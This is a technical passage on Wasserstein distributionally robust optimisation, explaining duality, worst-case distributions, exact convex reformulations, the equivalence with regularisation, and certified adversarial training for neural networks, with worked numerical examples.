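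The formula can fail at a radius of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sample with all its probability at 0 and a loss that is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. The expected loss is 0 at radius zero, but at any positive radius the adversary can move all the probability slightly away from 0 and raise the expected loss to 1. The dual expression varies continuously with the radius, so it gives 1 even at zero.

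### What the worst-case distribution looks like

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten records right and labels cannot change. For three of the correct records, the nearest input that the classifier labels differently is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 away. For the other six, it is at least 0.5 away. Under order 1 with a radius of 0.05, the ten records can move a total of 0.5.

The adversary first causes the errors that need the shortest moves. The records at 0.1 and 0.2 use 0.3 of the total. The remaining 0.2 is half of what the record at 0.4 needs, so half of that record's weight crosses the boundary and the other half stays put. The error rate rises from 10% to 35%. The optimal λ is $1/0.4=2.5$. At this λ, an error is worth causing if it needs a move shorter than 0.4 but not a longer one, and at exactly 0.4 the adversary is indifferent.

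If labels can change and κ is 0.3, the adversary needs a budget of at most 0.3 to turn any correct record into an error. After moving the two nearest records, it has enough budget left to flip the label on two-thirds of another record's probability mass, which brings the error rate to 36.7%. That record can be any of the other seven, even one far from the boundary.

Gao and Kleywegt describe the same greedy procedure for the probability that a system leaves a safe region. In Blanchet and Murthy's version, the worst-case probability of an event equals the nominal probability of a larger event, which includes every point that can be moved into the original event at a transport cost of at most $1/\lambda$. The equality is exact if no probability lies at the cut-off, unlike in this example, where the divided record lies there.

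Gao and Kleywegt prove that, for any sample of $n$ points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ atoms (points that carry probability). In this distribution, at most one data point is split between two destinations, and every other point keeps its full weight and either moves or stays where it is.

This follows from the dual formula. At the optimal λ, the adversary moves each data point to a destination that maximises the loss minus λ times the transport cost. Several destinations may tie, some near and some far, and the adversary chooses how much weight to send to each so that the total transport cost equals the allowed limit. Choosing these weights is a linear program with a single constraint shared by all the points, so it has a solution in which at most one point is divided.

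Considering only plans that move whole data points therefore loses little. In the classifier example, such plans reach an error rate of 30% instead of 35%, and for a 0/1 loss the gap is at most the weight of one record. Gao and Kleywegt show that there is no gap for concave losses on a convex data space when the cost is convex in the destination. For other losses that grow no faster than the distance, they divide each data point into $K$ equal pieces and show that the gap vanishes as $K$ grows.

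### Infinite and unattained worst cases

The quadratic example had a finite answer because squared distance grows as fast as the loss. Under order 1, the penalty grows only in proportion to distance, so $\zeta^2-\lambda|\zeta-1|$ has no upper limit for any λ. The dual value is therefore infinite, and so is the worst expected loss. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move a small share $m$ of the probability by a distance of $0.5/m$, which adds roughly $0.25/m$ to the expected loss. This increase grows without limit as $m$ shrinks.

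Gao and Kleywegt capture the general rule with a growth rate,

$$G=\limsup_{d(\zeta,z_0)\to\infty}\frac{\ell(\zeta)-\ell(z_0)}{d(\zeta,z_0)^p},$$

where $z_0$ is any fixed point. If $G$ is infinite, the worst expected loss is infinite at every positive radius. If $G$ is finite, so is the worst expected loss, and the optimal λ is at least $G$. In the quadratic example under order 2, $G$ is 1, which is why smaller values of λ gave infinite bounds.

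The order must therefore be high enough for the loss. In linear regression with squared error, order 1 and no limits on the inputs, every model that uses the inputs at all has an infinite worst-case loss, so the criterion cannot rank these models.

Restricting the data to a bounded range makes the worst expected loss finite, but the range may then largely determine its value. In the two-point example under order 1, with the same sample and radius, the worst expected loss is 6.5 if values must lie between −10 and 10, and 51.5 if they must lie between −100 and 100.

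The worst expected loss can also be finite without any distribution reaching it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single data point at 0, order 1 and the loss $\max(0,z-1)$. This could be the unmet demand of a shop that holds one unit of stock and has never had a customer. For λ below 1 the inner supremum is infinite. For λ of 1 or more the best move is to stay at 0, where the loss is 0. The dual value is therefore $r$, at $\lambda=1$. The adversary can only approach it by moving ever less probability ever farther, as a radius of 1 illustrates:

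| Share of probability that moves | Distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

No distribution in the ball gives an expected loss of exactly 1, because the loss is smaller than the distance from 0 at every point other than 0. Gao and Kleywegt compare this with the case where the loss is $z$ and $z$ cannot be negative. The worst expected loss is again $r$, but the adversary attains it by moving all the probability a distance of $r$.

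For data in ordinary Euclidean space, Gao and Kleywegt state exactly when a worst-case distribution exists. One always exists if some optimal λ is greater than $G$, as in the quadratic example, where λ is 3 and $G$ is 1. If the only optimal λ equals a positive $G$, one exists only if moving data to the best destinations can use exactly the whole budget. In the shop example, the only best destination is the starting point, which uses none of the budget, so no worst-case distribution exists. Under Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's assumptions, one exists if the set of possible data is closed and bounded or the loss is concave.

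Training uses only the value of the worst expected loss, so it is unaffected when no distribution attains that value. The lack of a worst-case distribution does matter for stress tests, in which an analyst examines a decision under the distributions that raise its expected loss the most. For those cases, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct a sequence of distributions whose expected losses approach the worst value.

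### Training with the dual

Restoring the model parameters θ turns the original min-max problem into

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_\zeta\big\{\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda c(z_i,\zeta)\big\}.$$

If the loss is convex in θ, the objective is jointly convex in θ and λ. For fixed θ and λ, the $n$ inner searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Each inner search can still be hard. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, note that the supremum usually makes the objective non-smooth and has a convenient form only for particular losses and data spaces. Some of those cases lead to finite convex programs. Villuendas and colleagues instead replace the supremum with a smooth approximation. Another option is to search for a bad ζ from each data point, but if the search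 stops at a local maximum, it underestimates the supremum, and the computed value may no longer be an upper bound on the loss within the ball.

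## Problems that can be solved exactly, and their link to regularisation

In the dual problem, an uphill search from each data point tries to maximise the loss minus λ times the ground cost. The ground cost is convex if it is a norm, or a norm raised to a power above 1. Subtracting it from a concave loss leaves a concave function, so any local maximum the search finds is global. Few training losses are concave, but many are the maximum of a few concave functions. For example, the hinge loss of a support vector machine, $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$ with labels $y=\pm1$, is the larger of two affine functions of $x$, which are concave. The search can run on each function separately and keep the best result.

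Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this to turn their order-1 dual into a finite convex program when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible data values form a closed convex set. Convex duality replaces each inner maximisation with a minimisation, which merges with the minimisation over λ, so no search over data values remains. Kuhn and colleagues extend the result to every order. They add that a maximum of such functions can approximate any continuous loss on a closed and bounded set, although a close approximation may need very many of them.

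Some losses with jumps also qualify. One example is a loss that equals 1 when a system leaves a safe region with flat sides and 0 otherwise. Each side gives a piece that equals 1 beyond that side and minus infinity elsewhere. These pieces are concave, and the original loss is the maximum of these pieces and zero.

| Loss | Possible data | Ground cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of finitely many affine functions | region with flat sides | order 1, 1-norm or ∞-norm | linear program |
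| Largest of finitely many concave functions | closed convex set | any order, any norm | finite convex program |
| Convex | no limits | order 1, any norm | average loss plus a slope penalty |
| Quadratic, convex or not | no limits | order 2, Euclidean norm | semidefinite program |

A semidefinite program is a convex problem with constraints on the eigenvalues of matrices, and standard software can solve it at moderate sizes.

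### The linear program

Suppose the loss is $\max_{k\le K}(a_k\cdot\zeta+b_k)$ and the possible data are the points with $C\zeta\le h$. Each row of this system describes a flat wall, such as the requirement that age is not negative. Under order 1, the worst expected loss equals the value of

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\lambda,\,s,\,\gamma}\quad&\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad& b_k+a_k\cdot z_i+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(h-Cz_i)\le s_i,\\ &\lVert a_k-C^{\top}\gamma_{ik}\rVert_*\le\lambda,\qquad \gamma_{ik}\ge0,\end{aligned}$$

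with one set of constraints for every data point $i$ and piece $k$. The dual norm $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the largest value of $a\cdot v$ over all moves $v$ of length at most 1. It measures how fast a linear function with slope $a$ can rise per unit of distance.

The variable $s_i$ is an upper bound on the loss, net of the transport penalty, that the adversary can achieve from the data point $z_i$. In the constraint on $s_i$, the term $b_k+a_k\cdot z_i$ is the value of piece $k$ at $z_i$, and $h-Cz_i$ is the vector of slacks at $z_i$ in the inequalities $Cz \le h$. The vector $\gamma_{ik}$ assigns a multiplier to each inequality. The constraint on $\lambda$ then requires $\lambda$ to cover only the part of the slope $a_k$ that these multipliers do not offset.

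To see why these constraints are enough, take any possible $\zeta$. Since $\gamma_{ik}\cdot(h-C\zeta)$ is not negative, adding it to the piece cannot lower its value, and rearranging gives

$$a_k\cdot\zeta+b_k\;\le\; b_k+a_k\cdot z_i+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(h-Cz_i)+(a_k-C^{\top}\gamma_{ik})\cdot(\zeta-z_i).$$

The last term is at most $\lambda\lVert\zeta-z_i\rVert$, so the piece minus the transport term is at most $s_i$. Linear programming duality shows that the best multipliers on the support constraints make this bound exact.

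Take the shop from the previous section, with one unit of stock and a single past demand of 0. Its loss is $\max(0,\zeta-1)$, and its worst expected loss is $r$ when demand is unlimited. Suppose instead that demand cannot exceed 2. The constraints are then $-1+2\gamma\le s$ and $|1-\gamma|\le\lambda$ for the sloping piece, and $s\ge0$ for the flat piece. Setting $\gamma=0$ ignores the demand limit and gives $\lambda=1$ and a value of $r$. Setting $\gamma=\tfrac12$ allows $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $s=0$, which lowers the value to $r/2$. This is optimal for radii below 2, because the adversary can reach it by moving a share $r/2$ of the probability to a demand of 2.

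If distance is measured by the 1-norm, which sums the absolute changes in all features, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, and the constraint on λ splits into linear inequalities. The ∞-norm also leads to a linear program, while the Euclidean norm leads to a slightly more general convex program. The program's size grows in proportion to the number of data points and the number of pieces, and does not depend on the radius. To train a model or optimise a decision at the same time, the modeller lets $a_k$ and $b_k$ depend on the model parameters or the decision. The problem stays convex if that dependence is linear and the allowed parameters or decisions form a convex set, as in a support vector machine.

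### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tried their program on a simulated market with ten assets. Each asset's yearly return was the sum of a mean-zero shock common to all assets and a normally distributed part specific to that asset. The mean of the specific part rose from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth, and its dispersion also rose tenfold. The investor divided capital among the assets, without short-selling, to minimise the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. This objective has only two affine pieces.

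The training sets contained 30, 300 or 3,000 returns, and each simulation ran 200 times. As the radius grew from zero, the true performance of the robust portfolio consistently improved up to a critical radius and then deteriorated. The portfolio also moved towards equal weights of 10% in every asset as the radius grew.

To compare their method with others, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the radius from 28 values between 0 and 0.9, training on 80% of the data and validating on the rest. The resulting portfolios tended to do better out of sample than those from ordinary sample averaging and from another robust method based on a goodness-of-fit test. Five-fold cross-validation improved them slightly further but took five times as much computation.

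All the test returns came from the same distribution as the training returns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a moderate radius counters overfitting, but it did not test the portfolios under distribution shift.

### From wall prices to a norm penalty

The drift towards equal weights has a simple explanation. With no limits on the data there are no walls, and the terms with γ disappear from the program. The smallest allowed $s_i$ is then the ordinary loss at $z_i$, and the smallest allowed λ is the largest dual norm among the slopes. The worst expected loss becomes

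$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)\;+\;r\,\max_{k}\lVert a_k\rVert_*.$$

In the portfolio problem, a return among the worst 20% counts once in the mean and fifty times in the tail average, so the steepest slope is 51 times the vector of portfolio weights. The experiment used the 1-norm, and the dual norm of the weights is the largest weight. The robust investor therefore minimises the sample objective plus a penalty of $51r$ times the largest weight. At a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 5.1 for a portfolio with a single asset and 0.51 for one with equal weights. As the radius grows, the penalty dominates and the optimal portfolio approaches equal weights, which minimise the penalty. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that this limit also holds if the investor rules out losing more than 100% on any asset.

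For every convex loss under order 1 with no limits on the data, the formula holds with the largest dual norm replaced by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss between any two points. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for any loss, any order and any restriction on the data, the average loss plus $r$ times this constant is an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. The bound holds because moving probability by a given distance cannot raise the loss by more than the steepest slope times that distance. For the shop with a demand limit of 2, the bound is twice the true value.

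Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients, which discourages models that fit the sample closely by using large coefficients. For a linear model, the ground cost determines the kind of penalty. Suppose the coefficients are 3 and 4. An adversary who must split one unit of movement between the two features puts it all on the feature with coefficient 4, so the penalty is 4. If the adversary can move both features by a full unit, the penalty is $3+4=7$. This is the 1-norm penalty of the lasso, which tends to set many coefficients to zero. Euclidean distance gives a Euclidean penalty of 5. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017) states that the shape of the ambiguity set determines the type of regularisation and its size determines the weight of the penalty. A ground cost that weights the features unequally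 produces a weighted penalty.

Sometimes the penalty has no effect on the decision. In the newsvendor problem, cost rises by the sale price $p$ for each unit by which demand falls below the order. This rate is the same for every order size, so with no limits on demand the robust formulation adds $pr$ to the expected cost of every order, and the best order is the same at every radius $r$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why ordinary sample averaging does surprisingly well in such problems. If the vendor rules out negative demand, however, a radius as large as the average demand lets the adversary reduce demand to zero, and the best order falls to zero.

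### Classification with fixed and changeable labels

Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ is the margin, a number that is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Like the hinge loss, this loss never falls by more than 1 when the margin rises by 1. Moving an input by one unit changes the margin by at most $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. With an infinite label cost, no limits on the inputs and order 1, the worst expected loss is therefore

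$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(m_i)+r\lVert\theta\rVert_*$$

for both methods, where $L$ is the hinge or the logistic loss.

A finite label cost $\kappa$ gives the adversary one more option for each record, which is to keep the input and flip the label. The flip turns the margin $m_i$ into $-m_i$. For logistic loss this raises the loss by exactly $m_i$, because $\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$. Substituting the option into the dual formula gives

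$$\min_{\lambda\ge\lVert\theta\rVert_*}\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(m_i)+\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big].$$

A correctly classified record lies $m_i/\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ from the decision boundary. At the lowest allowed λ, a flip is therefore worthwhile only for correctly classified records more than $\kappa$ from the boundary. If there are none, the finite label cost adds nothing and the norm penalty remains exact.

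Suppose that $\lVert\theta\rVert_*=2$, $\kappa=1$ and $r=0.05$, and that one record in a hundred has a margin of 5 while the rest have margins below 2. Flipping the label of the record with margin 5 uses 0.01 of the budget and adds 0.05 to the expected loss. The adversary uses the remaining 0.04 to move inputs, which adds 2 per unit of budget, or 0.08. The total increase is 0.13, compared with 0.10 when labels are fixed. If more than a share $r/\kappa$ of the records lie beyond distance $\kappa$, the budget is too small to make all the flips that add more loss per unit of budget than moving inputs does, and the optimal $\lambda$ rises above $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$.

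Training a classifier this way discourages very large margins, because a confident prediction incurs a large loss if its label turns out to be wrong. The problem is still jointly convex in θ and λ. Kuhn and colleagues report that the hinge loss, a smoothed version of it and the logistic loss all give tractable convex programs when the inputs are unrestricted. When the inputs are restricted, the hinge loss still has an exact program because it is piecewise affine. The logistic loss is not piecewise affine, so its penalty formula becomes an upper bound.

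### Linear regression and the square-root lasso

For regression with absolute error, order 1 and fixed outcomes, the penalty is again $r\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. Allowing outcomes to change has a different effect here than in classification. If the ground cost is κ per unit of change in the outcome, the adversary can raise the expected loss by $1/\kappa$ per unit of radius by changing outcomes, and the penalty becomes $r\max(\lVert\theta\rVert_*,1/\kappa)$. This penalty is constant while $\lVert\theta\rVert_*\le 1/\kappa$, so it does not shrink coefficients whose norm is below that level, whatever the radius.

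Squared error needs order 2, as the growth rates in the previous section imply. Let $e_i=y_i-\theta\cdot x_i$ be the error on record $i$, let $M$ be the mean of the squared errors, and write $N$ for $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. Outcomes are fixed and inputs have no limits. If the adversary moves an input by a distance $t$ in the most harmful direction, the absolute error grows from $|e_i|$ to $|e_i|+Nt$. The inner problem is therefore

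$$\sup_{t\ge0}\;(|e_i|+Nt)^2-\lambda t^2.$$

For $\lambda>N^2$ the best distance is $t=N|e_i|/(\lambda-N^2)$, and the value is $\lambda e_i^2/(\lambda-N^2)$. Averaging over the records and writing $\mu=\lambda-N^2$ turns the dual problem into

$$\min_{\mu>0}\;M+N^2r^2+\mu r^2+\frac{MN^2}{\mu}.$$

The minimum is at $\mu=N\sqrt M/r$, where the last two terms add up to $2rN\sqrt M$. The worst expected loss is therefore

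$$\big(\sqrt M+r\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2.$$

For the two-point example in the previous section, with an error of 1, a norm of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the formula gives the same value, 2.25. Substituting the optimal μ into the best distance gives $t_i=r|e_i|/\sqrt M$. The adversary therefore moves each record a distance proportional to its current error and leaves perfectly predicted records where they are.

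Minimising the square is the same as minimising $\sqrt M+r\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. When the ∞-norm measures the movement of inputs, the penalty is the 1-norm of the coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso. Its penalty weight does not depend on the units of the outcome. If someone records prices in pence instead of pounds, the best coefficients, the root mean squared error and the penalty all grow 100-fold, so the same radius gives the same model. In the ordinary lasso, the squared error grows 10,000-fold and the penalty 100-fold, so the modeller has to change the weight to get the same model.

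The table compares two models, one with a root mean squared error of 1.0 and a norm of 2, and the other with an error of 1.2 and a norm of 1.

| Radius | Worst loss, error 1.0 and norm 2 | Worst loss, error 1.2 and norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 2.25 |

The closer fit has a lower worst-case loss than the flatter model at a radius of 0.1, the same at 0.2 and a higher one at 0.3. At 0.3, choosing the flatter model reduces the worst-case loss by 0.31 but adds 0.44 to the loss if the data do not change.

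### Small radii and the gradient of the loss

Most models are not linear, and their losses have no single slope. For small radii an approximate version of the penalty still applies. If a smooth loss has gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i)$ at a data point, a short move of length $t_i$ raises it by about $\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i)\rVert_*\,t_i$. Under order 2 the mean of $t_i^2$ cannot exceed $r^2$. The adversary does best by making each move proportional to the size of the gradient, so that

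$$\text{worst expected loss}\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+r\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i)\rVert_*^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For an order $p$ above 1, the exponent 2 becomes $q=p/(p-1)$. The approximation assumes that the loss grows no faster than distance to the power $p$, and the gradient is taken only over features that can move. In linear regression the gradient norm is $2|e_i|\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, and the approximation omits only the term $r^2\lVert\theta\rVert_*^2$ from the exact formula. For the model with error 1.0 and norm 2, it gives 1.4 instead of the exact 1.44 at a radius of 0.1, and 2.2 instead of 2.56 at 0.3. The approximation also applies to neural networks, for which an exact program is usually unavailable.

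The approximation can fail under order 1. In the shop example without a demand limit, the loss is flat around the only data point, so its gradient there is zero. Yet the worst expected loss at a radius of 0.1 is 0.1, because the adversary can move a little probability far out, to where the loss is steep. Order 2 penalises such long moves more heavily, so the worst expected loss is only $r^2/4$, which is 0.0025 at the same radius.

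### Does the equivalence rule out protection against shift?

One could argue from these results that Wasserstein DRO is only regularisation, that regularisation is a remedy for overfitting, and that the method therefore gives no protection when the target distribution really differs from the source.

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is equivalent to regularisation under particular conditions. The equivalence is exact at every radius for linear models with convex losses of bounded slope, if the Wasserstein distance has order 1, labels are fixed and inputs are unbounded. It is also exact for linear regression with the order 2 distance. The simple formula fails when inputs are bounded or labels can change, and for nonlinear models the gradient penalty is only an approximation. These exceptions do not defeat the objection that the method is only regularisation, because its most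 common uses are close to the exact cases.

Regularisation reduces overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues cite its empirical success as a reason to hope that robust models will do the same. The same penalty can also protect against distribution shift. If a logistic regression has an average training loss of 0.40 and a norm of 2, its penalised loss at a radius of 0.1 is 0.60, which is also the largest expected loss under any distribution within 0.1 of the sample. That bound holds whether the target differs from the sample through chance or through a real change, and whatever the modeller's reason for adding the penalty.

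A valid bound may still be of little use. A misclassified record has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so an expected loss of 0.60 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 87%. The worst case under order 1 also moves a vanishing share of the data ever farther in the most harmful direction. Real shifts seldom look like that, and the loss they cause may be far below the bound.

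The more serious limitation is that the penalty does not depend on which feature will change. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity about equally well. One model puts a coefficient of 2 on the first sensor and ignores the second, and another does the reverse. Their norms are equal, so they have the same worst-case loss if they fit the training data equally well. If recalibration later shifts all the second sensor's readings by 0.1, the first model is unaffected, but the second model's expected loss can rise by up to 0.2. If the second sensor was slightly more accurate in training, the model that relies on it has the lower worst-case loss at every radius.

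A Euclidean penalty offers a partial hedge. Putting a coefficient of 1 on each sensor gives nearly the same predictions as either model, reduces the norm from 2 to about 1.4, and halves the exposure to the recalibrated sensor. An engineer who knew which sensor was going to change would remove that exposure altogether, but increasing the radius of a uniform ball shrinks the coefficients of both sensors. Because of the equivalence, the method guarantees protection against small movements in any direction but cannot favour the features that will stay the same.

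### Where exact solutions become hard

When the loss is convex in the data, the slope penalty is exact under order 1 but can still be hard to compute. Finding the steepest slope of a convex loss means maximising a convex function over a convex set, and such a problem can have many local maxima. Kuhn and colleagues give a simple example, a loss that adds a linear function of the data to the Euclidean length of a linear transformation of the data. With distances in the ∞-norm, computing the worst expected value of this loss is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known efficient method. Linear models avoid this difficulty because their steepest slope is a norm of the coefficients.

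Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found no simple exact reformulation for convex losses that are not made of finitely many affine pieces when the data are limited to an arbitrary convex set. They offer the slope penalty as an upper bound. Their general program also gives a valid upper bound when the pieces of a loss are not concave, but this bound may be loose.

Some problems look hard only because of how they are written. The loss in a newsvendor problem with 20 products has two affine pieces per product, and combining them gives $2^{20}$ pieces, more than a million. If the ground cost adds up the movements in each product's demand, the adversary's search separates by product, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's program needs 40 pieces per data point.

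Two-stage problems can be harder to solve exactly, depending on which data are uncertain. In these problems, someone commits to a plan, observes the uncertain data, and then chooses the cheapest corrective action. For example, a company might build warehouses first and ship goods after learning prices and demand. If only the shipping prices are uncertain, the cost of the best response is the smallest of several linear functions of the prices. This makes it concave, so the worst expected cost can be computed with a linear program of manageable size. If demand is uncertain, the cost is the largest of many linear functions, one for each corner of a region defined by the dual of the shipping problem. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. For example, 60 constraints can define a 30-dimensional cube, which has more than a billion corners.

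Evaluating a fixed decision can also be much easier than finding the best one. For a system with a given safe region, a linear program gives the worst-case probability of leaving that region. If the region depends on the decision, the program contains products of unknowns and is no longer convex.

Discrete features make the problem harder because the possible data no longer form a convex set. If all features are discrete, a program can list every possible record, but 30 yes/no features already allow more than a billion combinations. A linear classifier makes the search easier. Suppose that changing any yes/no feature adds τ to the distance between records, that continuous features are unbounded, and that labels are fixed. If the adversary changes $k$ yes/no features of a record, the most damaging changes are the $k$ that reduce its margin the most. Sorting the coefficients therefore replaces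 a search over all combinations, and a training algorithm can add constraints for the damaging combinations as it finds them.

The simple norm penalty no longer holds for such data, because a yes/no feature cannot move arbitrarily far. Under hinge or logistic loss, changing a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ raises the loss by at most $|\beta_j|$ and incurs a transport penalty of $\lambda\tau$. Coefficients of magnitude up to $\lambda\tau$ therefore add nothing to the worst case. Coding the answers as 0 and 1 and applying the formula for continuous inputs still penalises these coefficients, because that formula allows values that no record can take. The census data contain many categorical features, such as occupation, so a norm penalty on an income classifier gives at best an upper bound on its worst expected loss.

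## Neural networks, adversarial training and approximate algorithms

The exact programs in the previous section require the loss to be the maximum of a manageable number of concave functions of the data. A neural network passes its input through many layers of nonlinear functions, so its loss can rise and fall many times as the input changes. An uphill search for the worst perturbation can therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest. A cleverer search is unlikely to avoid this entirely. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

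### Fixing the price of transport

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up control of the radius. They fix the multiplier λ in advance and solve

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta,z_i),\qquad \phi_\lambda(\theta,z)=\sup_\zeta\big\{\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda\lVert\zeta-z\rVert^2\big\}.$$

The ground cost is squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to order 2, and labels cannot change.

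A large λ makes the inner search easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of $2\lambda$. If λ exceeds $L/2$, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere, a property called strong concavity. It then has only one peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly.

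Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a record $z$ from the sample.
2. Starting from $z$, take several gradient ascent steps on $\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda\lVert\zeta-z\rVert^2$ to find a perturbed record $\hat z$.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction that reduces the ordinary loss at $\hat z$.

The last step can treat $\hat z$ as fixed, even though it depends on θ, because near a peak a small change in $\hat z$ has almost no effect on the penalised loss. Under these smoothness conditions, the method approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, apart from an error that depends on the accuracy of the inner search. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps per record, and training took five to ten times as long as usual.

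The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so its gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Sinha and colleagues therefore used exponential linear units, whose slope changes continuously. In a two-dimensional test where the true boundary between the classes was a circle, their network learned a symmetric boundary, while a ReLU network trained in the same way learned a lopsided one.

### The certificate and its limits

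The penalised loss also gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Let $P$ be the source distribution. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability every model θ, radius $r$ and multiplier λ satisfy

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\;\le\;\lambda r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta,z_i)+\epsilon_n.$$

The ball here is centred on the source distribution, not the sample. The term $\epsilon_n$ accounts for the difference between the two and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The other two terms sum to the dual objective at a single λ, which is a valid bound for the ball around the sample by weak duality. This bound is exact when $r$ equals the root-mean-square distance between the records and their perturbed versions.

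At other radii the bound is looser. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and 1 and loss $z^2$, setting λ to 5 moves each point by 0.25. At a radius of 0.25, the certificate without $\epsilon_n$ is then 1.56, which equals the true worst case. At a radius of 0.5 it is 2.5, compared with a true worst case of 2.25, and at a radius of 1 it is 6.25, compared with 4.

The certificate is valid only if the inner search finds the true peak. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues report that the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at their main setting of λ. When they halved λ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. The term $\epsilon_n$ is also a problem because it depends on a measure of model complexity that can be enormous for deep networks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for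 security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. They also propose computing the first two terms on a test set, which removes $\epsilon_n$, but the bound then covers only distributions close to that test sample.

A more basic objection is that a λ large enough for the guarantee leaves the adversary very weak. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals $2\lambda$ times the distance moved. If the slope never exceeds 1 and $L$ is 100, λ must be above 50, so no record moves farther than 0.01. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that such a λ keeps the perturbed examples so close to the data that robust training is almost the same as ordinary training. They add that $L$ is very hard to bound for a real network. The steepest slope of the network's output is a simpler quantity, but even for that, loose upper bounds reach the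 order of a million for standard image classifiers such as AlexNet.

Sinha and colleagues accept much of this. They claim guarantees only for small to moderate perturbations and call their method a heuristic beyond that range. When they trained on MNIST with a larger budget, their method did better than the alternatives against imperceptible attacks but worse against large ones.

Sinha and colleagues saw their clearest gains in a control task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. In the robust version, an adversary perturbed the state after each training step. They then changed the physics of the simulator and measured how long the pole stayed up, averaged over 1,000 trials.

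| Change after training | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large improvements under shifts that the adversary did not directly simulate, but both agents stored their strategy in a table, so the experiment is only weak evidence about neural networks. The robust agent also learned faster in the unchanged simulator, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training in more situations.

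### Separate limits and shared budgets

Adversarial training is an older defence against small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a classifier to make a mistake. In its usual form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{\lVert u_i\rVert\le r}\ell(\theta,x_i+u_i,y_i).$$

The adversary can move each input by at most $r$ and cannot transfer unused allowance from one input to another. This is Wasserstein DRO of order infinity with fixed labels. The inner problem is again hard, so training relies on approximate attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to increase the loss, while projected gradient descent takes many steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

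A ball of finite order instead limits an average of the distances moved over all the images. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and they lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2 from the decision boundary. If each image can move by at most 0.5, an adversary can cause errors on the first two, so accuracy falls to 50%. With an order-2 radius of 0.5, the squared distances can add up to 1. Moving the first three images to the boundary uses 0.84, and the remaining 0.16 is enough to move 4% of the last image's weight there, so accuracy falls to 24%.

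The term "Wasserstein attack" can also refer to changes inside a single image. Such an attack treats brightness as mass and limits how much of it moves between pixels, and how far. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the right is then a small change, even though many pixels along its edges switch between black and white. This distance compares two images, whereas the distance in Wasserstein DRO compares two distributions over images. A modeller could combine them by using the distance between images as the ground cost in Wasserstein DRO.

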